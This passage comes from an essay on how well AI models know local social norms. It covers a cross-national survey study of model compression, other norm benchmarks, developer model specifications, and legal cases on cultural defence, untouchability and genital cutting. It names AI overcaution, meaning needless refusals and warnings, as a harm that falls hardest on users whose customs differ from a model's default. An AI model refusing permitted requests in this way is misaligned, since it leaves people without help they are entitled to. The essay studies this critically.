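$$\text{compression}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's estimates}}{\text{standard deviation of the survey averages}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the model makes societies differ as much as they really do, and a lower value would mean that it makes them too alike. The researchers also checked whether the model put the societies in the right order, using the correlation between its estimates and the survey averages.

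| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies, for one scene | Correlation across scenes, within one society | Average error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | −0.44 |

All four models understated the differences between societies by more than half, and they were poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scene. Even Gemini's correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation. Correcting for sampling error in the survey averages raised the compression figures only to between 0.47 and 0.54 and the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

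The high correlations within each society explain how the same kind of model can do so well on American norms. People everywhere rank the 150 scenes in a similar order, so a model that had learned only this shared order would score well in any single country. A test in one country therefore can't distinguish knowledge of local norms from knowledge of what nearly everyone thinks.

Within a society, the models spread their ratings between 1.33 and 1.58 times as widely as people did. They exaggerated the difference between a good and a bad moment to sing but understated the differences between countries, so a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain the understatement. On average, they also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, as the negative numbers in the last column show.

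Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.16 for arguing, 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. All the models did better on behaviour that people might call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. That is plausible, but the survey covered only 15 behaviours, so other explanations are hard to rule out.

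The models also made smaller errors for richer and more developed countries. But those countries were easier to predict because their norms tended to be more typical and their people distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable scenes. Once the researchers allowed for both factors, most of the advantage disappeared, and for some models all of it did.

### Language and the missing country

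The models had been asked in English, whereas people had answered in their own languages, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenes for 16 societies in a local language. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' answers varied more between societies, though still too little. Some of the added variation did not match real differences. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's language, the extra variation matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two.

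People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes the two countries useful to compare. No model reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. An assistant would have even less information about which country's manners to expect if its only clue were that the user was writing in Arabic.

The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. In three models, these ratings were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. Survey answers from between 3 and 23 other societies, depending on the model, were closer to these ratings than Americans' actual answers were. So a user who doesn't mention a country will probably get answers based on the model's idea of American manners, which differs somewhat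 from what Americans report.

Most of the models also did poorly at estimating how manners had changed. The four models estimated ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. Gemini got the direction of change right for 65 per cent of scenes, and the other three did so for between 46 and 52 per cent. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right for 56 per cent.

The survey's reliance on students probably isn't why the models did badly, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation with the students' answers only to 0.30. A more serious limitation is that developers have since released stronger models. Eriksson and colleagues used some of these, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to check drafts of the paper but didn't test them, so the results don't show what those models know. The results do give some reason to doubt that newer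 models automatically do better, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-5, although the two ran with different amounts of reasoning.

### Why compression matters

Suppose an AI agent is considering an act that people in one society rate at +1 and people in another at −1. Its designers have told it to refrain from anything people would rate below −0.7. A model with a compression of 0.5 and no other fault estimates the ratings at +0.5 and −0.5. Both are above the limit, so the agent goes ahead in both societies. This is right in the first, but people in the second find the act clearly inappropriate. The model's estimates correctly show which society is stricter and that people there disapprove, but they understate that disapproval enough to put the act within the agent's limit.

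One could try to fix this by doubling the estimated differences. That works here because the model has the societies in exactly the right order, but real models don't. If *r* is the correlation across societies and *c* is the compression, the best straight-line correction is

$$\text{real difference from the world average}\approx\frac{r}{c}\times\text{estimated difference}$$

With a perfect correlation and a compression of 0.5, the multiplier is 2. GPT-5's average correlation of 0.27 and average compression of 0.49 give a multiplier of about 0.55. For a typical scene, the agent would therefore make smaller errors by shrinking the model's differences further, because so much of the difference it estimates between societies is wrong. For kissing, where the correlation is 0.62, the multiplier would be about 1.3 if the compression is average, so some stretching would help. Stretching every estimate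 would often make the agent too bold in some places and too timid in others.

The models' general strictness can hide the problem. If GPT-5's average error of −0.32 applied to this act, the estimate for the second society would drop from −0.5 to −0.82, and the agent would refrain, which is correct but only by luck. The same error would also make the agent refrain from an act its designers meant to allow, one that people everywhere rate at −0.5.

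### Tests that come closer to boundaries

The survey mostly left out boundaries, so results on it are only indirect evidence of what models know about entering, taking, touching and insulting. Some older tests cover these more directly.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) described everyday situations from 75 countries, many about visiting people, eating with them or giving them presents. Models had to say whether what someone did was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Along with each situation, the model saw the rule that applied in the easiest version, the country and a general value in a harder one, and only the country in the hardest.

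Even when told the relevant norm, the best models answered fewer than 82 per cent of questions correctly, while people answered more than 95 per cent correctly. When given only a value and a country, the models scored below 60 per cent and people still scored above 90. The first gap reflects weak reasoning rather than a lack of local knowledge, because the models had been told the norm and still misapplied it. Today's models reason much better, so that gap has probably narrowed.

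An agent may also know a norm but fail to apply it during a task. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024) introduced CASA, a test of agents that shop online or use discussion forums for someone. In one task, the user wants to buy wine as a gift in Iran, and a good agent should point out the problem and still be helpful. The agents showed awareness of the relevant norm less than 10 per cent of the time, and when a web page misled them, they broke a norm more than 40 per cent of the time. The same models did much better when answering questions without operating a website. Better instructions and further training both helped.

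| Test | Models | Closest it comes to a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Touch, through kissing, and insult, through cursing and shouting. Nothing on entry or taking |
| *NormAd* | Open and closed models available in 2024 | Entry and taking, through the manners of guests, hosts and gifts |
| *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* | Agents built on models from 2024 | Offence, through purchases and forum posts |
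| TaarofBench | Five models from 2024 | Taking and permission, through ritual offers and refusals |

The tests most relevant to boundaries therefore used models that are now two years old, while the newest models took the least relevant test. None of the four tests covers whether a visitor may walk across a field, whether a relative may open a drum of meat, or who signs for an operation. The models did best on kissing, but they may know less about putting a hand on a patient's shoulder, which people have less reason to write about.

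### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers could respond by writing local norms into the instructions they train models on, but Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly chosen to describe how a model should exercise judgement.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how its general-purpose Claude models should behave. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of separate principles with a long explanation of its reasons, to help models handle situations that no list foresaw. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude to keep a very strong default toward conventional, expected behavior and to respect basic norms that most people share, such as those against murder, lying and abuse. Where ethical traditions disagree, Claude should lean towards cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of people could accept. It should also be wary of reducing the world's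 diversity.

Anthropic says Claude should weigh many values, including the rule of law, legitimate authority, and human communities and traditions. It also forbids Claude from helping a business act illegally against its own users, for example by collecting their data without authorisation. To follow this rule, a model has to know which country's data law covers the user and what that law requires.

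OpenAI published a new edition of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values in the new edition is care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This edition also has a new default about social norms and a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Developers and users can direct the model within limits that OpenAI sets.

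The word "relevant" leaves the model to decide whose norms apply, which is the hardest part. An assistant that drafts a message from a Swede to a colleague in Riyadh has at least two sets of manners to choose from, and a model that doesn't know which countries are involved is likely to default to its idea of American manners. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, makes a related complaint about the new edition in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He argues that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

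Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Even a model that followed either document perfectly could offend people if it was wrong about their norms, because behaving conventionally requires knowing the conventions.

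### Learning more

The most direct remedy is to teach models more about local norms, and targeted teaching can work, as it did with Persian ritual politeness. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) instead generates cultural norms to align models with their context. But if a language model supplies those norms, it may pass on mistakes that other models already share.

Local people make different mistakes from AI models, which is why Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues got their best estimates of American norms by combining people with models. A company entering a new country could plausibly do the same with a small panel of local people, for far less money than a full survey. The panel would have to include people who aren't customers, and the company would have to consult it again as manners changed. The panel would still miss families and individuals who differ from the local average.

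### Inferring from context

An AI can also learn a lot from the situation it is in. A robot could learn more about a household from a row of shoes by the door than from a national average, and a user's earlier messages may show how formal she likes to be. This approach is close to what Hadfield wants from AI, and unlike a survey, it adjusts to individuals.

Observation is often incomplete, as when Pintupi visitors' requests to hunt went unrecorded, and sometimes intrusive. Punishment is an informative sign of a norm, but a robot that waits to see someone punished may be punished first. A robot that watches a family in private to learn its privacy norms may already be violating them. Remembered context has a narrower limitation, which is that it mostly concerns the user, while the boundary may belong to her husband, her landlord or a stranger.

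### Asking

Suppose a cleaning robot in a hotel finds a small rug on the floor of a guest's room. It may be an ordinary rug or a prayer mat that the guest doesn't want a machine to touch. Let *p* be the chance that the guest would mind the robot moving it. Say that offending the guest costs 10 units, leaving the floor dirty costs 3, and interrupting the guest with a question costs 1. If the guest says no, the floor stays dirty as well. The expected costs are

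$$\text{move it}=10p,\qquad \text{leave it}=3,\qquad \text{ask}=1+3p$$

The robot should ask when *p* is between about 14 and 67 per cent, move the rug when *p* is lower, and leave the rug alone when *p* is higher.

The calculation shows that compression can also keep a robot from asking when it should. If a fifth of guests in some country would mind, the robot should ask before moving the rug. A model that makes societies look too alike might put the figure at 5 per cent because that is typical elsewhere, and the robot would then move the rug without asking. So an AI that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to ask will ask too rarely in the places that differ most from what it expects. Designers could correct for this by making it ask more readily in countries where nobody has tested it.

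Questions also become more of a burden as they add up. One question about a rug is courteous, but a robot that also asks about the slippers, the curtains and the glass by the bed is a nuisance. It can ask fewer questions by remembering the answers, if the guest is happy for it to do so. If nobody is available to answer, the robot has to choose between the other two options, and with these numbers it should leave the rug whenever *p* is above 30 per cent.

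### Choosing what every plausible norm permits

An AI can avoid asking which norm applies by doing only what would be acceptable under every norm that might. It can knock at every door, hand in every lost ring and address every stranger formally. This requires little local knowledge, and little is lost when the cautious act is nearly as useful as the bolder one.

The less accurate an agent's estimates are, the more behaviour it must avoid to be safe. Suppose an agent must avoid anything people would rate below −0.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models in absolute terms, and its estimates missed the survey average by 0.68 points on average. If the agent leaves a margin of that size, it has to refrain from everything it estimates below −0.02, which is nearly everything it places in the lower half of the scale. With GPT-5.4, whose average miss was 0.93, it would have to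 refrain from anything it estimates below +0.23. Since both models already rate behaviour as less acceptable than people do, many of these refusals would be unnecessary.

Needless refusals also harm people. Someone planning a first visit to her fiancé's family abroad may get a page of warnings when she wanted to know whether to bring flowers. A moderation system that removes anything that could insult somebody will remove jokes between cousins. People whose habits differ most from the model's default are likely to meet more of these refusals, because more of what they do looks risky to an outsider. Designers can limit the harm by making the AI most cautious about acts that nobody can undo, and letting it risk small mistakes that an apology would settle.

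Sometimes no act is acceptable under every plausible norm. When an Iranian guest declines tea, the host should offer it again under one norm and take her at her word under another. When a scan shows cancer, some families expect the doctor to tell the patient, while others expect to be told before the patient is. Doing nothing is still a choice, because it leaves the guest without tea and the patient without her diagnosis.

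## Whose norms apply when they conflict or wrong people

An AI that could predict every local norm would still have to decide when to follow one. One society's norms may allow an act that another's forbid, and a norm may degrade some of the people who live under it. People who share a culture also argue about what its norms are. Surveys can measure how common these arguments are, but they can't determine which side an AI should take.

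### A Yoruba ceremony in England

In *R v. Adesanya* (1974), a Nigerian woman living in England stood trial for cutting the cheeks of her two sons, aged nine and fourteen, in a Yoruba ceremony. *Multiculturalism without Culture* (Phillips, 2007) reports that the boys took part willingly, the cuts were unlikely to leave permanent marks, and Nigerians in Britain probably didn't know that English law forbade the practice. The court still convicted her, but gave her an absolute discharge, which meant she received no punishment.

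The court used English norms to decide that she had crossed her sons' boundary and that nobody could waive it, and let Yoruba custom affect only her sentence. Poulter (1990), in *The Limits of Pluralism*, explains that English judges generally apply one standard of guilt to nearly everyone, but may consider a defendant's customs and ignorance of English law when sentencing. Parliament sometimes changes the standard itself, as when it excused Sikhs in turbans from wearing crash helmets.

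The English standard is itself partly based on custom. Ear-piercing, tattooing, boxing and the ritual circumcision of boys are lawful exceptions to the ban on injuring people. The Court of Appeal in *Mohammad Alazawi v R* (2026) quotes an earlier judgment in which the judges admitted that such exceptions "reflect the values of society recognised from time to time by the judges". An English mother who has her baby's ears pierced does not need to cite her culture as a defence, because the law already allows it.

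### Renteln's limited defence

Alison Renteln, an American political scientist, argues in *The Cultural Defense* (2004) that courts should let culture affect the outcome of a case if the defendant's claims about it are true. A court would ask whether the defendant belongs to the group, whether the group has the tradition, and whether the tradition influenced the defendant at the time. Renteln excludes cases where leniency would cause irreparable harm to others. This exception is meant to rule out murder, rape, child abuse and wife beating.

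The *Adesanya* court didn't check this. Renteln complains that nobody established whether Nigerians still commonly practised scarification or whether the cuts followed an accepted pattern. Madella (2017), in *Cultural Defence*, notes that the judge called the custom "Nigerian", although Nigeria has many peoples with different customs.

Renteln's limit is attractive for AI because it depends on the harm, not on which culture is involved. It is less clear how the limit applies to a lasting scar, which could be a sign of belonging in one place and a disfigurement in another, and the limit does not specify who decides.

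Feminist critics worry about whom the cultural defence protects. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin saw a conflict between the two and thought that controlling women was among the main aims of most cultures. In New York in 1989, Dong Lu Chen received probation for killing his wife after learning of her affair. A single expert witness had testified about Chinese norms. According to Coleman's *Culture, Cloaked in Mens Rea*, lawyers still disagree about whether evidence of an immigrant's culture should be admissible to show what he intended. Coleman has argued elsewhere that the interests of victims, who are mostly women and children, should come first.

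In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, Volpp replies that setting the two causes against each other assumes minority women are victims of their cultures. It also hides the other forces that affect their lives and the choices they make. Phillips shares the concern about violence but worries more about stereotypes. By 2007 she knew of only one British case in which a man who killed a woman had used culture to reduce murder to manslaughter.

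Two cases she describes show why. Bashir Begum Bibi was sentenced to three years for helping to import cannabis. The Court of Appeal cut this to six months, reasoning that her Muslim upbringing had taught her to obey men. Zoora Shah, who had poisoned a man with arsenic, said only after her trial that he had beaten and raped her and forced her into prostitution. The court partly accepted that honour could have kept her silent, but refused a retrial. It called her "an unusual woman" whose way of life might not have left her much honour to protect. In an earlier article, *When culture means gender* (2003), Phillips concludes that cultural arguments work best when they match what the mainstream already believes about men and women.

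An AI that adjusts its answers to a user's background could make the same mistake, accommodating women who fit its picture of their culture and disbelieving the others. *On the Boundaries of Culture as an Affirmative Defense* adds that a cultural standard is itself something outsiders impose on an individual. It is safer to use culture as evidence of what a particular person knew or meant. 1MCB, a group of English barristers, reports such a case, in which parents had taken their daughter to a healer in Malawi, who rubbed herbs into cuts on her back and chest. The defence argued that culture had a bearing on whether they had harmed her "wilfully", which the prosecution denied, and the parents were acquitted.

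### When people share no place

The court could apply English law to Adesanya because she and her sons were in England. People who meet online have no shared location to determine which law applies. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), an American publisher argued that an Australian businessman should sue it in the United States, where it had put its article online. Australia's highest court let him sue in Victoria, where people had downloaded and read the article and he had a reputation to protect.

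A similar rule suits private messages, since the recipient is the one an insult hurts. An AI translating a Swede's message to a colleague in Riyadh should check it first against the colleague's norms of politeness, as far as it knows them, and tell the sender about anything that might offend. But the recipient's norms shouldn't decide everything. If a manager demanded a humiliating form of address from a foreign employee, the employee's boundaries would matter too.

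Public posts are harder because, if every reader's norms counted, the strictest norms would apply to everyone. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Facebook post insulting the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. It held that EU law doesn't stop a national court from ordering the removal of such a post worldwide, within the limits of international law. An Austrian court's ruling on an insult could therefore keep someone in Texas from reading it.

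Platforms can instead hide a post only in countries where it is unlawful. Each country's law then applies only within that country, but this doesn't help a woman who objects to strangers anywhere seeing her private photograph. Members of an online group can also agree to its rules when they join. An AI moderator could then apply those rules without guessing each member's nationality, but people outside the group would not have agreed to them.

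### A norm that makes people untouchable

In these disputes, each side can usually offer the other some respect, but untouchability denies respect to one side. Its rules treat contact with people from certain castes as polluting. They may bar Dalits, as many of these people call themselves, from a shared well, a temple or the cups other customers use.

These rules have the same parts as any other boundary norm. Higher-caste people claim to hold the boundary, it extends to their kitchens and water pots, and a Dalit crosses it by touching them. An AI could learn these rules as readily as it learns not to open a stranger's refrigerator. But they treat a person's mere presence as an injury to others, whereas an ordinary boundary protects people from certain acts.

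Article 17 of India's constitution, in force since 1950, abolishes untouchability and forbids its practice in any form. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, was born into an untouchable caste. A 1955 law makes it a crime, for example, to bar someone from using a public restaurant's utensils because of untouchability.

Untouchability is still practised in India. The India Human Development Survey of 2011–12 asked some 42,000 households whether anyone in the family practised it. People who said no were then asked whether a Dalit could enter their kitchen or use their utensils, which was a good way to find people who follow the rule but wouldn't call it untouchability. About 27 per cent of households practised it in some form, counting both answers. The figure is old and relies on people admitting to something illegal, so it can't give today's rate.

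In *Sukanya Shantha v Union of India* (2024), the Indian Supreme Court struck down provisions in state prison manuals that assigned work by caste. Some reserved cleaning for prisoners from communities supposedly accustomed to it, and one required cooks of "suitable caste". These provisions were still in the manuals more than seventy years after Article 17 took effect, so an AI that treated official manuals as a reliable guide to Indian law would have assigned prison work by caste.

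### Female genital cutting

Female genital cutting, which UN agencies call female genital mutilation, means removing part or all of the external female genitals, or otherwise injuring them, for non-medical reasons. It has no health benefits and can cause severe bleeding, infection, childbirth complications and death. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone it, including about 144 million in Africa and 80 million in Asia. UN agencies estimated that about 4.4 million girls were at risk in 2025.

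Mothers and grandmothers often arrange female genital cutting, sometimes because they fear that an uncut girl won't be able to marry. An AI that judged the practice by whether the family meant well would often approve of it. But the boundary belongs to the girl, and she is usually too young to consent to something irreversible. In *Culture Childhood and Rights*, Freeman (2019) groups the practice with slavery as something that cannot be allowed on cultural grounds. He agrees with the lawyer Philip Alston that culture must not become a "metanorm which trumps rights".

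English law leaves even less room for custom in female genital mutilation than it did in Adesanya's case. A surgeon may operate on a girl's genitals if her physical or mental health requires it, but under the Female Genital Mutilation Act 2003 courts must ignore anyone's belief that custom or ritual requires the operation. The Act also protects adult women, even if they consent. This is a problem for the consent view, which seems to allow an adult to choose the operation freely. *Legislating against adult women's consent to female genital mutilation* (Lasseko-Phooko, 2024) examines how African states deal with the same question. One defence of such laws is that families may pressure women to consent, but the argument for protecting children doesn't depend on whether that defence succeeds.

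Many people in practising communities oppose the cutting. According to UNICEF, about two-thirds of the population in the affected countries of Africa and the Middle East want it to end. That average includes people from groups that never practised it, but support can be low even where most women have been cut. UNICEF reported in 2013 that 76 per cent of women in Burkina Faso had undergone cutting but only 9 per cent thought it should continue. An AI that assumed most women there approved of cutting because it was common would have been badly wrong.

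Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) found disagreement within villages too. They studied 45 communities in Sudan, where girls usually have henna put on their feet when they are cut, and used the henna on girls starting school to estimate how many families had cut their daughters. They found families who cut and families who didn't living side by side, whereas nearly all families in a village should cut, or nearly none, if they do it only because everyone else does.

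Vogt and colleagues (2016) then made films in which members of a Sudanese family argue about whether to cut their girls. In randomised experiments, people who saw the films had more favourable attitudes towards uncut girls, although attitudes are easier to change than practices. The films drew on arguments that Sudanese families were already having, so an AI advising a hesitant mother could likewise tell her that many women like her have decided against cutting. It should refuse to help arrange the cutting, whatever it learns about her village's norms.

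### No culture speaks with one voice

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that cultures are not isolated from one another and that the members of a culture don't all share a single moral outlook. Anyone who describes a people's morality has to decide which members' accounts to trust, and those members may gain from being believed. She also holds that people, not cultures, keep practices going, and that people can question the practices they inherit. In an earlier article, she describes "affected ignorance", in which people choose not to find out that something they do is wrong.

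Madella discusses an American case in which two Iraqi immigrants, aged 28 and 34, faced charges of sexually assaulting the teenage sisters whose father had forced them to marry the men. Some people thought the marriages were typical of Iraqi culture, while others said that such marriages had once been common in Iraq but had become rare. A court that accepted the father's account would have favored one generation's version of the norm over another's and ignored his daughters' version.

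Gambians have had the same kind of dispute in public. Parliament banned female genital cutting in 2015, although nearly three-quarters of Gambian women had undergone it. Some religious leaders defended the practice as part of Islam, and a legislator introduced a bill to repeal the ban. Other Gambians, including women who had been cut, campaigned to keep the ban, and parliament rejected the bill in July 2024. An AI asked for "the Gambian norm" would do better to describe this dispute than to present the law, those religious leaders' view or the most common practice as the norm.

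Moody-Adams can accept that norms exist. Some practices are nearly uncontested, and an AI can report them with confidence. Her argument matters most when a norm favours the people who describe it, because the people it burdens may have had little chance to record their own version. An AI that learns from written sources should therefore look for what women say about family honour and what Dalits say about access to wells.

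### Treaties as a shared minimum

If cultures can't be trusted to set their own limits, designers could look for a minimum standard in the human rights treaties that most governments have accepted. Poulter proposed using these treaties to decide which minority customs English law should recognise. He would ask whether refusing to recognise a custom would deny someone a human right, and whether the custom itself violates one. On this test, courts must provide an interpreter for a defendant who doesn't understand English, and the law must ban slavery and female circumcision.

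The main texts are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a non-binding statement from 1948, and the binding treaties that followed. They fix some boundaries and leave a great deal open:

| Boundary | What the texts fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Body | No torture, slavery or medical experiments without free consent | How close to stand, and which relative may decide for an unconscious patient |
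| Home | No arbitrary or unlawful interference | How much land around a house belongs to it, and when a visitor may enter |
| Property | Under the Declaration, everyone may own property and nobody may lose it arbitrarily | Who owns what, and what people must share |
| Honour | No unlawful attacks on honour or reputation | Which words or pictures count as an attack |

Property has the weakest protection. Governments could not agree on a general right to it in the two main covenants of 1966, although several regional treaties include one. Words such as "arbitrary" and "unlawful" leave each country to decide much of what counts as a violation of the home or of honour, so an AI would still have to learn the local rules.

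Governments can also weaken a treaty with reservations, statements that they will not be bound by parts of it. The convention on discrimination against women requires governments to work against customs based on the idea that either sex is inferior. Saudi Arabia joined with a reservation that it need not follow any term that conflicts with Islamic law. India declared that it would apply the duty to work against such customs in line with its policy of not interfering in a community's personal affairs without that community's initiative and consent. Moody-Adams would ask who gives consent for the community. Reservations must not defeat a treaty's purpose, and other governments have objected to some of them, but a government that makes one usually remains a party anyway.

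The reach of international law is disputed even for untouchability. The UN committee on racial discrimination holds that its treaty covers caste, because the treaty bans discrimination based on "descent". India disagrees, though its own constitution is stricter about untouchability than the treaty is.

Critics say that human rights are Western values presented as universal. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Saudi Arabia was among the eight countries that abstained. Defenders reply that the drafters included Peng Chun Chang from China, Charles Malik from Lebanon and Hansa Mehta from India, who had "all men" changed to "all human beings". Critics can answer that Chang and Malik had studied at American universities.

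Later events give defenders a better reply. African governments explicitly banned female genital mutilation in their own 2003 treaty on women's rights, which more than forty have ratified. Ambedkar and other Indians put Article 17 into a constitution they wrote for themselves. An idea's origin also doesn't determine whether it is sound, and a Dalit barred from a well doesn't need a Western theory to object. These arguments support a short list of protections better than every clause of every treaty.

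### Two sets of cups

Suppose the owner of a tea stall in an Indian village buys a serving robot and tells it to keep a separate set of cups for Dalit customers. The regulars expect this, and some have beaten men who took the wrong cup.

A norm-independent rule based on information flow would find no violation, because handing someone tea in a different cup sends nothing through anyone's skin or walls. The rule would give the robot no reason either to enforce the separation or to refuse. Davidad's more ambitious aim, a rule against excluding people from cooperation, might cover the case, but someone would first have to define exclusion.

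The outline view supports both following the rule and refusing to. In Altman's terms, the regulars are controlling other people's access to themselves, which people do everywhere. But the rule also makes some people's standing depend on other people's choices, so Kant's equal right gives the robot a reason to refuse.

On the creation view, the norm exists, but the robot need not obey it. Valentini's conditions exclude the norm because it isn't morally permissible. Leibo and colleagues would look for an arrangement that lets people live together, and the robot would have to make sure the arrangement did more than keep the regulars calm. Hadfield's AI would see the village punish a Dalit for using the wrong cup, while the courts can punish the owner for providing two sets of cups. The robot needs a reason to put the courts first, and it can't get one by watching the village.

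Under the consent view, the AI would ask the customer. He may say that he prefers his own cup, but if he says so because he fears a beating, he hasn't freely given permission. Asking the regulars would be worse, because it would treat them as entitled to decide who may use the shared cups.

The robot should refuse to keep two sets of cups. The treaties support this, and Indian law requires the owner to serve everyone alike. Anthropic's ban on helping a business act illegally against its users would also support this. But the robot shouldn't hand a Dalit customer one of the regulars' cups without warning, because he could suffer for it later, when the robot is off. If the owner agrees, it could serve everyone in identical paper cups. That wouldn't change anybody's beliefs about pollution, but no customer would have to drink from a cup that marked him as inferior.
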